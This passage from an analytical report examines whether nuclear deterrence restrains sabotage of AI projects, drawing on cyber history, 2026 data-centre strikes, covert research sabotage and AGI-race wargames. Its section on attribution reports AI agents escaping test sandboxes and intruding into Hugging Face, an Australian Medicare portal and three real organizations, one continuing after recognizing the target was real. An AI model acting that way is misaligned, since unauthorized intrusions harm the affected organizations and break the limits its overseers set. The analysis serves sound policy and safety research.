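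That comparison concerns whether nuclear weapons prevent severe attacks. The paradox also holds that nuclear stability makes smaller attacks more common, but the cyber record offers little support for this claim. Nuclear powers are responsible for much of the world's known state hacking, but their large intelligence services and powerful enemies could also explain this. Researchers cannot easily compare rivals before and after they acquired nuclear weapons, because every nuclear state except North Korea had them before cyberattacks between states became widespread.

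The limits of cyberattacks and covert sabotage, along with the fear of non-nuclear retaliation, explain most of the record so far. Nuclear weapons would matter more if one nuclear power considered causing serious damage in another's homeland, a case that has not yet happened.

### When restraint might break down

Healey and Jervis argue that the past few decades have been unusually calm for the major powers, and that states may not keep restraining their cyberattacks in an acute crisis. In calm periods, hacking can relieve pressure, as it did in June 2019. But increasingly harmful hacking could itself cause a crisis. A crisis that began over something else could also make governments more willing to use cyber tools they had been holding back, and less willing to tolerate being hacked.

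"The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability" uses the term "escalation inversion" for the most dangerous situation, in which war seems likely and each side may want to hack first to gain surprise. Waiting also risks losing access, because a victim that discovers an intrusion can close it. A government that has spent years gaining access may therefore have to use it before it is lost. The paper quotes James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, who called the incentives to begin a war with major attacks on computers and satellites "enormous". The reasoning resembles Wohlstetter's argument about vulnerable bombers, but here the vulnerable weapon is secret access to the other side's networks.

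A government that believed its rival was close to superintelligence would be in this kind of crisis, so data on hacking in calmer years would be a poor guide to what it would do.

Healey and Jervis also warn that confidence in restraint can undermine it. Surveys suggest that Americans are less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a bombing that does the same damage. Many scholars find this reassuring, but an attacker could take it as a reason to attack. This resembles the low-risk mechanism, except that the attacker relies on the public's tolerance of hacking instead of the nuclear stalemate. The attacker might also rely on that tolerance in a crisis, when it no longer exists.

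### Secret weapons and hidden sabotage

A government can display its missiles to deter a rival without making them much less effective, but if it reveals how it would break into a network, the rival can fix the flaw.

In *The Cyber Commitment Problem and the Destabilization of Nuclear Deterrence*, Gartzke and Lindsay examine cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. The attacker knows that the victim's deterrent may not work but cannot reveal this without losing its advantage, so the victim still trusts its deterrent. Both sides may then stand firm in a crisis, each believing that the other should back down.

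While Chinese hackers' access to American infrastructure was secret, it could not deter the United States from defending Taiwan. Once the United States discovered it, China could use it as a warning, but American companies could also begin removing the hackers.

Secrecy can also help a state make its rival give up a project. Vićić and colleagues model an undetected attack in which one state pursues a difficult project while another imposes sanctions and secretly makes the project perform worse. The victim mistakes the sabotage for its own failure, decides that success is unlikely and abandons the project to escape the sanctions.

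An example with invented numbers shows why this works less well when the victim suspects sabotage. Suppose a government thinks its project is equally likely to be sound or hopeless. A sound project fails a test 20% of the time and a hopeless one 80% of the time, but sabotage makes either fail every time. If the government rules out sabotage, one failed test raises its estimate that the project is hopeless from 50% to 80%. If it is certain the test was sabotaged, its estimate stays at 50%, because the test would have failed either way.

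| Chance of sabotage, as the government saw it before the test | Chance that the project is sound, as it sees it after the failure |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 48% |

If the sanctions are so harsh that the government will continue only when it thinks the project has more than a 30% chance of being sound, one failure ends the project if the government suspects no sabotage, but not if it thinks sabotage is as likely as not. The attacker also cannot safely stop, because without interference the project might pass its next test, which would raise the government's confidence to 80%. In Vićić and colleagues' model, too, the attacker may eventually be no better off than if it had never had the tool, but it has to continue the sabotage to keep the victim from becoming even bolder.

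AI research may be vulnerable to this kind of deception because much of it consists of running calculations and comparing the results. In 2026 security researchers described Fast16, malicious software from about 2005 that secretly altered the output of high-precision scientific programs. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, says that it was probably American and that it was used against Iran. Paganini (2026), in *Fast16*, is more cautious about who made it. Similar software in an AI company could make a good idea appear to fail when tested.

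Such deception fits poorly with MAIM, whose supporters want rivals to expect sabotage. It could also backfire in a close race, because a government that wrongly believes its own research is failing may conclude that its rival is about to win, which gives it more reason to launch a preventive attack.

### Attribution and false alarms

A government that remembers Stuxnet could also make the opposite mistake and blame a rival for an ordinary fault. Faults are common in large training runs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. In its 2024 paper on the models, Meta attributed most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, including a few cases in which chips silently produced wrong results. Fast16 would have looked like one of these silent errors to its victims. A company can normally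 take its time investigating such faults, but during a crisis officials might have to judge within hours whether a series of failures was an attack.

Leaders have retaliated for attacks that may not have happened. According to American intelligence agencies, President Vladimir Putin was convinced that the United States was behind the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of embarrassing financial records. Healey and Jervis say this belief was part of the reason Russia interfered in the 2016 election, which in turn led American hackers to disrupt a Russian troll farm. The Americans saw themselves as responding to Russian aggression, but Putin probably thought the United States had started it.

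AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, have made attribution harder. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face could tell an autonomous agent was responsible but did not know which model was behind it. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, OpenAI took about a week to trace the activity to its own test, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

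*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 of its own test runs, in which it found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models to attack fictional targets and had said they had no internet access. They did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, and they mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One model kept attacking after it recognized that its target was real, while a newer one stopped. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

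An OpenAI agent entered the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system in June 2026 and reached non-public files, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI waited nearly three months to disclose the breach, according to Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026).

Australia is an American ally, so nobody was likely to treat the incident as an act of war. If the same agent had entered a Chinese AI laboratory, Chinese officials would have had good reason to suspect the US government. The US might truthfully have said that a test had gone wrong, but it could have said the same after deliberate sabotage. Such accidents therefore make innocent intrusions look more suspicious and real attacks easier to deny.

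AI can also mislead the government that has to decide whether to act. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, CNN revealed that September. The report claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

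Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to write this up as an ordinary-looking intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it seem reliable. Officials examined the evidence more closely and stopped the operation when aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board.

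One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the episode "almost started a war". That may be too strong, because China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that people worried about rogue AI have paid too little attention to this kind of danger, in which humans act on a machine's mistake.

Officials checked the chatbot's claim about a ship against its cargo records just in time. A similar report that a rival's data centre was weeks away from producing superintelligence would be much harder to check, because inspectors could not tell whether it was true by looking inside the building.

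## Physical attacks on data centres and nuclear forces since 2022

In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine each attacked commercial data centres during wars they were already fighting. Ukraine had earlier struck parts of Russia's nuclear forces, and European governments suspect Russia of sabotage in NATO countries. These cases show how much damage physical attacks do to computing, and how Russia, a nuclear-armed state, has behaved as both victim and attacker.

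| Attacks in 2026 | Sites hit | Time out of service | Known loss of AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran on Amazon, March | Two in the United Arab Emirates, one in Bahrain | Data held only at two of the sites still inaccessible in September | Not disclosed |
| Russia on Kyiv, September | About ten | From two hours to complete shutdown | None reported |
| Ukraine on Yandex, October | Three of the company's six | Main functions of all services back in three weeks | Three supercomputers offline for at least two weeks |
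| Ukraine on Sberbank, October | One, still being built | Not yet in service | None in service |

### Iranian drones and Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The attacks on Amazon came on 1 March 2026, the day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing business. Another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The strikes also disrupted the power supply, and fire-suppression systems then caused water damage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Banks, payment companies and delivery services lost access to systems that ran on Amazon's machines.

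AWS divides its UAE region into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes took two of the three zones offline. This backup is designed for accidents, which seldom happen in two places at once. If each zone had a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given week, and the failures were unrelated, two particular zones would fail together in about one week in a million, but an attacker can choose to hit both.

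In September AWS said it could not restore data and resources held only at two of the damaged sites. Most customers had already resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College argue in the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* (2026) that Iran struck the data centres to punish American companies and their customers in the region, and to threaten further strikes if its demands were not met. A month later an attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate military targets.

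Iran may also have had a military motive. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the US armed forces use AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but they have not disclosed whether the strikes affected it. Nothing suggests that Iran was trying to slow the development of American AI, and these sites would have been poor targets for that, since the largest American training sites are in the United States.

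### Russia and Ukraine attack each other's data centres

Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications in mid-September 2026. NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought the Kremlin wanted "alternative defeat mechanisms" because its army was suffering setbacks. Russia said the data centres supported Ukraine's armed forces.

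The effects of strikes on Ukrainian data centres depended heavily on backups. A strike on 23 September disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, but one provider restored service to most of its customers within about two hours (Antoniuk, 2026, *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*). The telecommunications company Datagroup kept its services running from other sites. InternetUA's *Хмарні мішені* (2026) lists worse cases: Russian strikes destroyed the facilities of the hosting company MiroHost, and a second hit disabled a Cosmonova data centre that had survived the first. The Parkovyi data centre stopped operating after repeated strikes, but it had moved its clients' data to the European Union.

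Ukraine then attacked Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and taxi, delivery, payment and cloud-computing services. Its drones hit data centres at Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. President Volodymyr Zelensky called this retaliation, saying "We always respond in kind." *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) gives the three sites a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts. This is roughly an eighth of the power Colossus 2 uses for computing alone, and much of that capacity served ordinary cloud customers.

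Yandex lost three data centres in four days, but had practised for the loss of only one. The disruption spread to banking and ride-hailing, and some courts reportedly cancelled or postponed sessions, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). By 29 October the company had restored the main functions of all its services, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026).

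Some of the damage was permanent. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates that the lost cloud data could amount to about 100,000 terabytes. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data. Experts expected replacing the damaged equipment to take about six months, and Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

The effect on AI is harder to establish. The sites at Sasovo and Vladimir housed three supercomputers on which Yandex trains language models. In mid-October, four specialists cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) were convinced that the attacks had seriously damaged the company's computing capacity, because smoke and soot could have ruined electronics that the fires never reached. According to the article, replacing the chips could take years. But on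 26 October Yandex said that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, although The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reported that they were not yet running again.

Yandex has a commercial reason to play down the damage, and the specialists inferred the damage from how such buildings work. If the company is right, its AI research was set back by weeks. That would support the view of MIRI and of Wildeford and Delaney that a victim can recover fairly quickly from an attack on AI infrastructure.

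The machines were small, however, which must have made them easier to move. When Yandex announced them in 2021, they had a total of 3,776 Nvidia A100 chips, equivalent to about 1,200 H100s. Colossus 2 has nearly a thousand times as much computing capacity. Its owner could not move it to another building in a fortnight, and few other buildings would have enough power.

On 14 October Ukrainian drones hit Sberbank's unfinished data centre at Balakovo. Sberbank is Russia's largest bank and its other leading AI developer. The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Sberbank Data Center After Yandex Attacks* (2026) gives the centre's cost as $1.4 billion and its planned completion date as 2030. The bank's services continued normally. The regional governor said the strikes killed one woman and damaged several homes. Four days later Ukraine hit a data centre in St Petersburg that serves the social network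 VKontakte.

Russian officials began discussing how to protect data centres, while Yandex began reducing its dependence on any one of them. By November it was spreading its cloud computing across more locations and had turned on backups by default for new virtual machines, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). Mazarr recommends this kind of resilience, which should make the next attack less rewarding, although it came too late to help customers who had no backups.

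### Why data centres are hard to defend

Vogt and Kollars describe data centres as large, fixed sites that are expensive to build. The sites also depend on local power, water and data links, so an attacker can stop the computers without hitting them. One attack can disrupt every organization that uses the site. The newest campuses make this worse by concentrating more computing in fewer places. Vogt and Kollars mention a planned Texas site that would use eleven gigawatts, almost twelve times as much as Colossus 2 uses for computing.

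A drone carrying a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage to a data centre, and the defender has to cover every approach. Russia also has oil refineries, air bases and cities to protect, and not enough air defences for all of them. The same would be true of any large country at war. In peacetime a government could more easily guard a few very valuable sites, but it might not see the need until someone had attacked one.

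The United States and China have most of their data centres inside their own borders, which Vogt and Kollars think will protect them "from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". Iran could hit American data centres in the Gulf without attacking the United States itself, but a rival that wanted to stop the training of a leading American model would probably have to attack American soil, and its leaders would know how serious that was.

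Borders offer less protection against an attacker who is already inside the country, as Ukraine showed in its 2025 attack on Russia's bombers.

### Attacks on Russia's early-warning radars and bombers

On 23 May 2024 a Ukrainian drone attack damaged a radar station at Armavir, in southern Russia. A few days later Ukraine attacked a similar station near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan, though it is unclear whether the second attack caused any damage. These radars detect ballistic missiles, which gives Russia's leaders a few extra minutes to decide whether an attack is real and whether to retaliate before it lands.

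American officials told Kyiv they were worried about Ukrainian strikes on Russia's nuclear early-warning radars, according to The Washington Post. One said the stations had not supported Russia's war in Ukraine, and feared that Moscow might think its ability to deter the United States was weakening. A Ukrainian official replied that Russia was using the radars to monitor Ukrainian drones and missiles. Both could be partly right, because early-warning radars may also detect some conventional weapons.

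In the larger attack, Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine launched 117 drones on 1 June 2025 from trucks parked near several Russian air bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Zelensky said planning had taken a year and a half. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials told Reuters the drones had probably hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10.

Some of the aircraft were heavy bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia had been using the same types to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine had an obvious reason to attack them unrelated to the nuclear balance. Russia also saw them as part of its nuclear deterrent. Keith Kellogg, then President Trump's envoy for Ukraine, warned that attacking that deterrent raised the risk of escalation because nobody could be sure how Russia would respond.

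Data centres can also have both civilian and military uses. The same machines may hold a bank's records and run software for an army, and the attacker and the victim may disagree about which use matters.

### Russia's nuclear doctrine and its actual response

Russia's published nuclear policy appears to cover these attacks. Under the 2020 version, in force when Ukraine struck the radars, Russia might use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked critical state or military sites and disabling them would undermine Russia's nuclear retaliation. Russia kept this condition when it revised the policy in November 2024, and added that it would treat aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. That description could easily fit Ukraine and the United States.

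President Putin had been making nuclear threats since the start of the invasion. In February 2022 he warned that outsiders who interfered would face consequences they had never experienced, and he publicly put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. That September he said Russia would use all available means to defend its territory and that this was not a bluff.

Russia did not use nuclear weapons after either attack. On 6 June 2025, five days after Spider's Web, it launched more than 400 drones and about 45 missiles at Ukraine, according to the Ukrainian air force. Russia's defence ministry called the strikes a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts", but they were hard to distinguish from the rest of the war, since Russia had also launched 472 drones in the hours before Spider's Web.

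The doctrine allows this restraint because it permits Russia to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances without requiring it to. The attacks also did not come close to disarming Russia. Most of its long-range nuclear warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, which Ukraine did not hit, and other radars still worked after one was damaged. Russia kept its second-strike capability, so its leaders had no need to use their weapons before losing them. A nuclear strike on Ukraine would also have risked war with NATO and the loss of Chinese and Indian goodwill.

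Russia's threats seem to have made Western governments more careful. The United States, for example, did not let Ukraine fire American longer-range missiles into Russia until November 2024. The threats had much less effect on Ukraine, which was already fighting for its survival.

Two successful attacks also do not show that a third would be safe. India's 2025 strike on an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command did not lead to nuclear use either, but in each case the attacker was guessing how much damage the other side would tolerate. Several seemingly minor attacks could eventually leave a gap in Russia's warning system, and its leaders might not tell anyone when they began to worry.

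### Suspected Russian sabotage in Europe

Russia's suspected campaign in Europe is the closest recent case of a nuclear-armed state physically attacking members of a nuclear-armed alliance without going to war with them. The best-known count is in *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* (2025), by Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute. It lists 3 attacks in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. About a quarter were against transport, another quarter were against government targets, and most of the rest were against critical infrastructure or industry.

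Counts like this depend on what the researcher includes and whom investigators blame. The Associated Press, which also included cyberattacks and propaganda, had recorded 59 incidents by March 2025. Some cases may have been accidents. Ships have repeatedly damaged cables in the Baltic Sea by dragging their anchors, and Western officials have disagreed about whether the crews did so on purpose. Russia denies involvement.

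In July 2024, parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at freight depots in Germany, Poland and Britain. Western officials suspected Russian military intelligence of testing a way to start fires on cargo aircraft bound for North America. According to The New York Times, President Biden's advisers warned their Russian counterparts that the United States would hold Moscow responsible for an air disaster. No crash followed, though outsiders cannot tell whether the warning was the reason. The private warning suggests that American officials did not trust the conflict to stay small without intervention.

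European governments have mostly responded with arrests, sanctions and expulsions. Poland closed a Russian consulate after concluding that Russian intelligence was behind a fire that destroyed a Warsaw shopping centre, and in January 2025 NATO began extra patrols to protect cables in the Baltic. No NATO member has responded with military force. In December 2026 the EU's foreign-policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said that the union would create a mechanism for responding to attacks too small to trigger NATO's mutual-defence clause, according to a headline in Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

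Russia has attacked a stronger alliance in small, deniable ways and met a mild response, which looks like the stability-instability paradox. The case fits the shield mechanism if fear of nuclear war explains the mild response. The limited damage from most of the attacks could also explain it, since governments rarely respond to something like a warehouse fire by bombing another country, whether or not either side has nuclear weapons.

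The timing of the attacks is a bigger problem for the paradox. Russia and NATO have been able to destroy each other for decades, and that did not change between 2022 and 2024, so the nuclear balance cannot explain why the number of attacks rose more than tenfold in that period. Nuclear stability may have allowed the campaign, but the war and Russia's wish to punish the countries arming Ukraine explain the increase much better.

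AI sites could become part of this campaign. Vogt and Kollars expect that Russia may find ways to threaten the data centres now spreading across northern Europe, particularly through attacks short of open war. Police would probably investigate a fire at one of them before anyone considered a military response.

### The difference a war makes

Russia's nuclear weapons did not stop Ukraine from attacking Russian data centres, radars and bombers. But the stability-instability paradox concerns two nuclear-armed states, and neither Ukraine nor Iran has nuclear weapons. Ukraine therefore could not have answered Russia's attacks on Kyiv with a nuclear strike. The European campaign is the only one in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and there the attacker hid its role.

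A country already at war also has less to lose by attacking. In the worked example, *C* and *p* should include only the retaliation and the risk that the attack adds. Russia was already bombing Ukraine's power stations and cities, so Kyiv had little further retaliation to fear for hitting Yandex. A Chinese or American leader considering the first strike of a conflict would be putting an existing peace at risk. The frequency with which countries at war bomb data centres is therefore a poor guide to how tempting such attacks would be for countries at peace.

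The attackers' aims also differed from those of a state trying to prevent superintelligence. Iran, Russia and Ukraine wanted to hurt an enemy's economy, morale or armed forces, and a few weeks of disruption served that purpose well. Yandex and Sberbank lead Russian AI, but the Council on Foreign Relations cites a Russian university's estimate that the country is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Ukraine therefore had no need to fear what Yandex's next model would do. Preventing superintelligence would require a much longer delay, and the victim would have far more reason to fight back.

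Some American analysts want their government to consider in advance how it might act against a Chinese AGI project, but neither the United States nor China is known to have physically attacked the other's data centres. This may be because of deterrence, or because neither has had a strong enough reason to attack.

Wildeford and Delaney relied on a norm against bombing data centres, which the attacks have probably weakened. Three governments, one of them nuclear-armed, carried out such attacks within eight months of 2026, and two defended theirs as retaliation or as strikes on military support. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets again if the fighting in the Gulf resumed.

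## Game models, wargames and survey experiments

As far as the public knows, no government has yet had to decide whether to bomb a nuclear-armed rival's AI project, so researchers study hypothetical cases. They use mathematical models to work out what a rational government would do under stated assumptions, and wargames and surveys to see how real people respond to a fictional crisis.

### RAND's two models of the AI race

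*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race to AGI as a game between the United States and China. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own choice, is mutual sabotage.

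Invented payoffs for one of the two countries show how this can happen. The other country's payoffs mirror them.

| | Rival holds back | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 30 | 10 |
| **Sabotage** | 40 | 20 |

Sabotage adds 10 to a country's payoff whatever its rival does. Each country therefore sabotages the other, and both get 20, when both would get 30 if neither sabotaged.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. The last version includes catastrophic risks that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or AI that pursues goals nobody intended. These risks threaten both countries, so they could give both a reason to cooperate on limiting the spread of AGI.

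An earlier RAND model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, offers a different choice. Each country develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated one, which means putting less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one of them gets there first. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

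Here *A* is the payoff for getting AGI first and *B* the payoff for coming second. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still wins with probability *x*, which is below 0.5. Both countries lose *c* if either accelerates. The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone.

With invented values of *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, that gain is 16, so the result depends on whether the shared cost is above or below 16.

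| One country's expected payoff | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When *c* is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. When *c* is 30, neither wants to accelerate alone, but each would accelerate if it expected the other to. Mutual restraint is then stable if each country can convince the other that it is holding back.

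Repetition makes competition worse in Root's model, but Abraham and colleagues find that it can help if nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat works best when AGI is probably a long way off and careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime than a race would. It also requires each country to notice when the other has accelerated.

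Restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer. In a version where each country fixes its pace in advance, let *r* be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. Mutual restraint is stable if careful development earns a country enough extra in each round without AGI, compared with accelerating alone. The extra has to exceed

*r* / (1 − *r*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*)

With the values above and *c* = 10, the extra needed per round is about 0.7 if *r* is 10%, and 6 if *r* is 50%. A government that thinks AGI is imminent therefore has little reason to be patient, even if it has held back for years.

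### Adding nuclear war to the models

Neither model appears able to test the stability-instability paradox. RAND's summary of Root's model lists preemptive strikes and wonder weapons among the factors, but not nuclear retaliation. Abraham and colleagues leave out sabotage and combine great-power conflict with every other catastrophe in *c*. The countries incur *c* only when AGI arrives, so the game cannot represent a war over sabotage that starts before then.

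To include nuclear war in the first table, suppose that each act of sabotage adds a 1% chance of a nuclear war in which each country would lose 10,000, as in the worked example. The expected loss of 100 is much larger than the gain of 10, so both countries hold back. If a more stable nuclear balance cuts the chance to 0.05%, the expected loss is only 5 and both resume sabotage. This reproduces Snyder's claim, but only by assuming that a stable balance makes each act of sabotage much safer, which Schelling doubted.

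The danger may instead come mainly from retaliation. Suppose that one-sided sabotage is safe but mutual sabotage carries a 1% chance of nuclear war, which lowers its payoff from 20 to −80. A country still gains by sabotaging a rival that is holding back, but if the rival has already sabotaged it, it does better to accept the damage, for a payoff of 10, than to retaliate.

Game theorists call this chicken. Here it produces the shield mechanism, in which one side sabotages and the other tolerates it. Each country would like to be the saboteur, so both may attack at once, each expecting the other to give way. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI. That is reasonable in their model, where countries choose only how fast to develop it, but the conclusion would not follow if countries could also damage each other's projects.

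### Whether players attack the leader

The exercises that come closest to simulating a preventive attack on AI suggest that beliefs about what the winner would gain matter a great deal. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises each involve 10 to 16 people and last two hours. In most of them, participants play senior officials advising the US president on a crisis 12 to 18 months away.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. In the scenario, American intelligence first reports that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support.

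Players who thought that whoever got AGI first would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. They were more willing to consider steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that expectations about AGI drive the risk of preventive attack. But the summary describes the aggressive options only as actions to "counter China's AI progress", which could mean anything from export controls to sabotage.

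Intelligence Rising, a longer-running game about possible AI futures, provides more direct evidence of attacks. Drawing on the experience of people who had run 43 sessions over four years, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) found that races to develop AI were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game sometimes used military action when they believed they were falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying a world-transforming AI system. The game's developers had become more concerned about this over time.

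Players can also start a crisis without attacking anything. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The ban is some evidence of how the players behave, but the higher risk of invasion was the moderator's judgement.

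### How beliefs about the attacker change the response

In another RAND scenario, the players' side was the one under attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs that began in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former US government principals or staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

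The scenario opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | What players thought the response would require |
|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and moving forcefully to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
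| Terrorists | A broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading |

The players recognized that these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilize against China near Taiwan while asking China for help against a rogue AI. They looked for measures that would be useful whoever was responsible, such as better defences for critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Fear of another attack made them favour a more aggressive response, even though they were still unsure who had carried out the first.

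In the second turn, a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A government that had already moved against China would have antagonized the country whose help it most needed. The scenario's delay is plausible, since OpenAI took about a week to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own models.

The exercise also points to a limit on the restraint governments have shown after real cyberattacks. Most real attacks did little harm, but the one in the exercise killed people on American soil, and players thought such an attack by China would be an act of war. Sabotage that caused a fatal accident at a data centre might also be seen as an act of war, even if the saboteur had meant only to slow the work.

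### Red Kraken and other AI players

*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an exercise that CSIS ran on 21 July 2026 with members of two US House committees. A bipartisan group of them played Washington, and an AI agent, also called Red Kraken, played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

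The game took place during a crisis over Taiwan in summer 2027. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets, half of them traditional ones such as ports and railways and half connected with AI. To win at a target, a side needed three more tokens there than its opponent. Over three moves, the American team spread its defences widely while Red Kraken looked for gaps:

1. It concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days.
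2. It attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the companies that provide computer services to shippers.
3. It turned to AI-enabled logistics software that the Americans had left undefended, and corrupted the data used to plan shipments.

Red Kraken was trying to buy time during a crisis, much as a state might sabotage a rival's AI project to catch up. But the account describes the American team only as defending. Without a way to retaliate, the team could neither deter Red Kraken nor escalate, and the agent had no nuclear response to fear. The game shows how an attacker might choose its targets once it has decided to attack, but provides little evidence about whether fear of nuclear war would have stopped the attack.

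It is also uncertain how closely an AI player resembles the government it represents. Benjamin Jensen and Emily Harding, who wrote the CSIS account, think the exercise showed how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, and they want Congress to test draft laws against such agents. But three moves cannot establish that Chinese leaders would have made the same choices, and an agent trained on past operations may be a poor guide to a new kind of crisis.

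Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform policy without a safety case, a documented argument for its safety that others can check. One danger is that the same kind of model may both choose a country's actions and determine their results. If the model is wrong about how war works, the game's results could then seem to confirm the error. Matlin thinks the best use of such games today is to find faults in the AI systems that might influence real decisions.

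Experiments with AI players have also produced inconsistent results. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. Earlier studies had led them to expect escalation, but the states staged nuclear demonstrations and avoided war. When League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations.

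The researchers next changed the instructions instead of the weapons, telling one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. In the title of their War on the Rocks article, they acknowledge that nobody yet knows what makes AI players escalate. If small changes in the instructions matter, a designer could make an AI opponent cautious or reckless without intending to.

### Whether the means of attack matters apart from the damage

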